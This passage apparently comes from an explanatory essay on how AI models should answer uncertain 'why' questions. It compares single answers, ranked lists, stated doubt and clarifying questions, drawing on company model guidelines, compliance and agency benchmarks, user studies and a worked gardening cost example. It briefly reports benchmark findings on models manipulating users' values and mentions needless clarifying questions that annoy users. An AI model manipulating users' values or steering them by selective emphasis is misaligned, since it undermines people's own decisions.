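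OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should now help users make their own decisions and be transparent about what they do and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, because the form of a reply should suit the user, but kept objectivity as a firmer default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. So if a gardener plainly hopes she hasn't overwatered her plant, the model shouldn't give her a list of explanations that plays down overwatering.

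OpenAI's example of helping someone compare job offers is close to a range answer. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states this assumption and lets the person correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi adds that the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and should check with the user when she might not stand by her request after thinking it over.

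The emphasis on objectivity goes back to at least February 2025. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes a rule in that month's version against steering users by emphasising some perspectives and omitting others. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for explanations because some "why" questions have no good answer. If a gardener asks why singing cures root disease, she needs a correction rather than three candidate explanations.

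### Measured behaviour

A company's published intentions for a model aren't evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October update.

OpenAI has tested how closely its models follow an earlier version of its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 225 requirements using 596 short conversations. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

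These figures are weak evidence about any one requirement, since each had fewer than three conversations on average. The conversations were also simple and everyday, and an OpenAI model graded OpenAI models, though the researchers checked the grading guides against human labels. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each requirement is or how often it matters in real use.

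A model can follow its instructions without helping a user choose. In one of the test conversations, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three so that he can pick one for his partner. Only a reply with one haiku passes, because the developer's instructions take priority here, but that reply doesn't give the user the choice he asked for.

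*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, comes closer to measuring support for people's own thinking. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Language models wrote the users' messages and graded the replies. Support was low to moderate overall and varied widely between companies and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation.

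Both tests assess only the model's replies, so a model could pass by asking a gardener what she thinks is wrong, even if she learns nothing from the question.

### Objections to offering several answers

Presenting rival answers to a settled question can make it look unsettled. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. They distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts agreed and issues on which the experts were divided than participants who saw only the count.

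Koehler's result suggests that stating how much support each answer has isn't enough to prevent false balance if the model then argues equally for both. It is better to give one answer when the evidence strongly favours it, and to mention a rival only to explain why it fails. This fits Anthropic's approach of presenting several perspectives where consensus is lacking.

A list can also let a model avoid a judgement it could make. If a model has good evidence that overwatering is 95% likely but lists three causes as though they were equally plausible, it leaves out the most useful thing it could tell the gardener. A list can still commit the model to a judgement if it includes probabilities, such as "Overwatering is most likely, at about 60%, then nitrogen shortage at 25%." Comparing many such answers with the actual causes would show how accurate the model's percentages were.

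A ranked list contains a recommendation, and recommendations led people in Le and colleagues' experiment to follow more wrong answers. A designer who wants the model to be candid about its best guess has to accept some of that over-reliance.

Several explanations also take longer to read and compare, and Kornowicz's participants spent extra time on arguments with no clear gain in accuracy. The model can reduce the effort by putting its conclusion first and keeping each alternative to a sentence, so that a busy reader can stop early. But a reader who stops after the conclusion has in effect received a single answer.

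Finally, a model should give one answer when the user asks for one. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and a gardener who asks for the single most likely cause leaves little room for interpretation. Giving her several causes to protect her autonomy would be odd, since choosing what not to think about is part of directing her own inquiry. The model can still add a short warning if acting on the wrong cause would be dangerous.

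### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can express doubt without listing alternative answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered half of the questions correctly. For two of these groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

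People who saw the first-person wording were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expression of doubt. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant.

In this experiment, Kim and colleagues attached doubt to right and wrong answers alike, so that they could measure its effect without assuming that a model can predict its own errors. Even random doubt can help when a model is wrong half the time, but if a model were right 95% of the time, people would mostly be doubting right answers. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong could help more than this one did, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' expressed confidence and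 doubt poorly matched their accuracy.

A single answer with the doubt stated is quick to read and fits a request for one answer. But it doesn't tell the gardener what else to check. That omission mattered less to the participants because their questions had only two possible answers, yes and no.

### Asking instead of answering

Some questions collect facts that the model lacks, such as whether the plant has moved recently, and others prompt the user to reason. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry and colleagues, 2023) tested the second kind with 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. Some got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and others got the explanation reworded as a question.

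A flawed statement about a plant might be "My fern gets a lot of water and its leaves are yellow, so the water must be to blame." The explanation would be that one fern can't show this. The statement reworded as a question would be "If one fern gets a lot of water and has yellow leaves, does it follow that the water is to blame?" People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help.

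Two features of the experiment favoured questions. The AI was always correct, so its questions always drew attention to the right place. People could also answer by rereading the statement, because any logical flaw was in the text. A question like "What else turns leaves yellow?" is much harder for someone who doesn't know the other possible causes.

Questions become a nuisance when the user only wants a job done. Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but also says that needless questions on simple tasks make Claude annoying.

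### Letting people think first

The model could also give the same answer later, after the user has worked on the problem alone. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 people in the United States. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for dropping lawsuits against it. They had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had all the documents, for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

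The essay score mainly counts valid arguments and references to the documents. Recall is how many of the seven documents people could summarise the main idea of afterwards. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
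| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

With 10 minutes for the task, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than people who got it at the end, when many couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The results therefore don't quite support Zhi and colleagues' conclusion that early access impaired performance when people had enough time. The evidence is stronger that the effect of when people get the chatbot depends on how much time they have. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less than people who never had it.

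The last column is the most relevant to range answers. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the offer before that, and then added about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One person wrote the essay, then asked whether the city should accept the offer and got a list of pros and cons, so the chatbot supplied the other side after the person had already formed a view.

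A more even count of arguments doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, because the measure counts a weak argument for the offer the same as a strong one. Participants also never faced a second problem without the chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether delay builds a lasting skill. But it gives some support to first asking a gardener who isn't in a hurry what she suspects.

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released chatbot modes that build in some of this delay. ChatGPT's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode give hints and guiding questions instead of a finished solution. The companies' descriptions of these modes aren't evidence that students learn more from them. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial worked similarly and partly reduced the harm of unrestricted access, but students couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot when they got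 stuck. Users of these products can switch, so an independent evaluation should let students do the same and test them later without AI.

### Two invented cases

In two illustrative cases with invented numbers, the possible causes are overwatering, nitrogen shortage and root disease. The model correctly gives these causes probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, respectively, in the first case, and 40%, 35% and 25% in the second.

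The model can reply in one of three ways:

1. It names overwatering, and the gardener treats the plant for that.
2. It lists all three causes and the signs of each. She inspects the leaves and roots, which always reveals the cause.
3. It asks whether the oldest leaves yellowed first, then names the most likely cause.

Suppose she loses 10 points for treating the wrong cause, 2 for inspecting the plant and 0.5 for answering the question. If the model names overwatering in the second case, it is wrong 60% of the time, so she loses 6 points on average.

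Suppose again that the oldest leaves yellow first in 80% of plants with a nitrogen shortage and 20% of plants with either of the other problems. For 100 plants like the one in the second case, the answer to the question would be "yes" for 41, of which 28 would lack nitrogen, and "no" for 59, of which 32 would be overwatered. If the model named the most likely cause after each answer, it would be right about 28 + 32 = 60 plants, compared with 40 without asking. In the first case, overwatering remains the most likely cause whatever she answers, so the question can't improve the diagnosis.

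The table shows the average number of points she loses.

| Situation | Probabilities | One answer | List and inspection | Question, then one answer | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plant | 95/3/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | One answer |
| Ordinary plant | 40/35/25 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | List |
| Inspection costs 5 | 95/3/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | One answer |
| Inspection costs 5 | 40/35/25 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | Question |
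| A mistake costs 100 | 95/3/2 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 | List |
| A mistake costs 100 | 40/35/25 | 60 | 2 | 40.5 | List |
| A mistake costs 1 | 95/3/2 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.55 | One answer |
| A mistake costs 1 | 40/35/25 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.9 | One answer |

The best reply depends on the plant's value as well as the probabilities. If inspecting the plant counts as a loss of 2 points, the list is better than one answer when a mistake would lose more than 40 points, even though overwatering is 95% likely. In the second case, the threshold is only about 3.3 points. For a cheap pot of basil, one answer is best in both cases, because she can try something else if the first treatment fails.

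The list does well partly because the gardener inspects the plant. If she picks a cause at random from an unranked list, she loses 6.7 points on an ordinary plant in either case. That is slightly more than the loss from one answer in the second case, but 13 times the loss from one answer in the first. Compared with a single answer, an unranked list therefore does the most damage when the model has the best grounds for giving one.

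Some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose missing root disease would let it spread through her greenhouse, a loss of 500 points. In the first case, the average loss from giving one answer is then 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 10.3 points, nearly all of it from the least likely cause. The model should mention root disease and how to recognise it, but it could leave out nitrogen shortage.

A model often has no information about how much a plant is worth. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the reply that would be best across all of them. Suppose overwatering is 95% likely, and adding a sentence about the other explanations and how to check for them leaves each reader 0.1 points worse off. Readers with ordinary plants can ignore it. A reader who would lose 100 points from a mistake can inspect the plant and cut her average loss from 5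 points to 2. The extra sentence is worthwhile if more than one reader in 30 has such a plant.

The best reply also depends on what the gardener wants from the conversation. If she wants to learn and has time, the model could first ask for her own diagnosis. In the first case, it could confirm or correct her diagnosis and explain why nitrogen shortage doesn't fit. In the second, it could show her the evidence for all three causes and let her inspect the plant. If she is leaving for the airport in ten minutes, it should tell her what to do straight away. If she has asked for one cause and nothing else, it can say "overwatering" in the first case and "overwatering, but that's more likely wrong than right" in the second.
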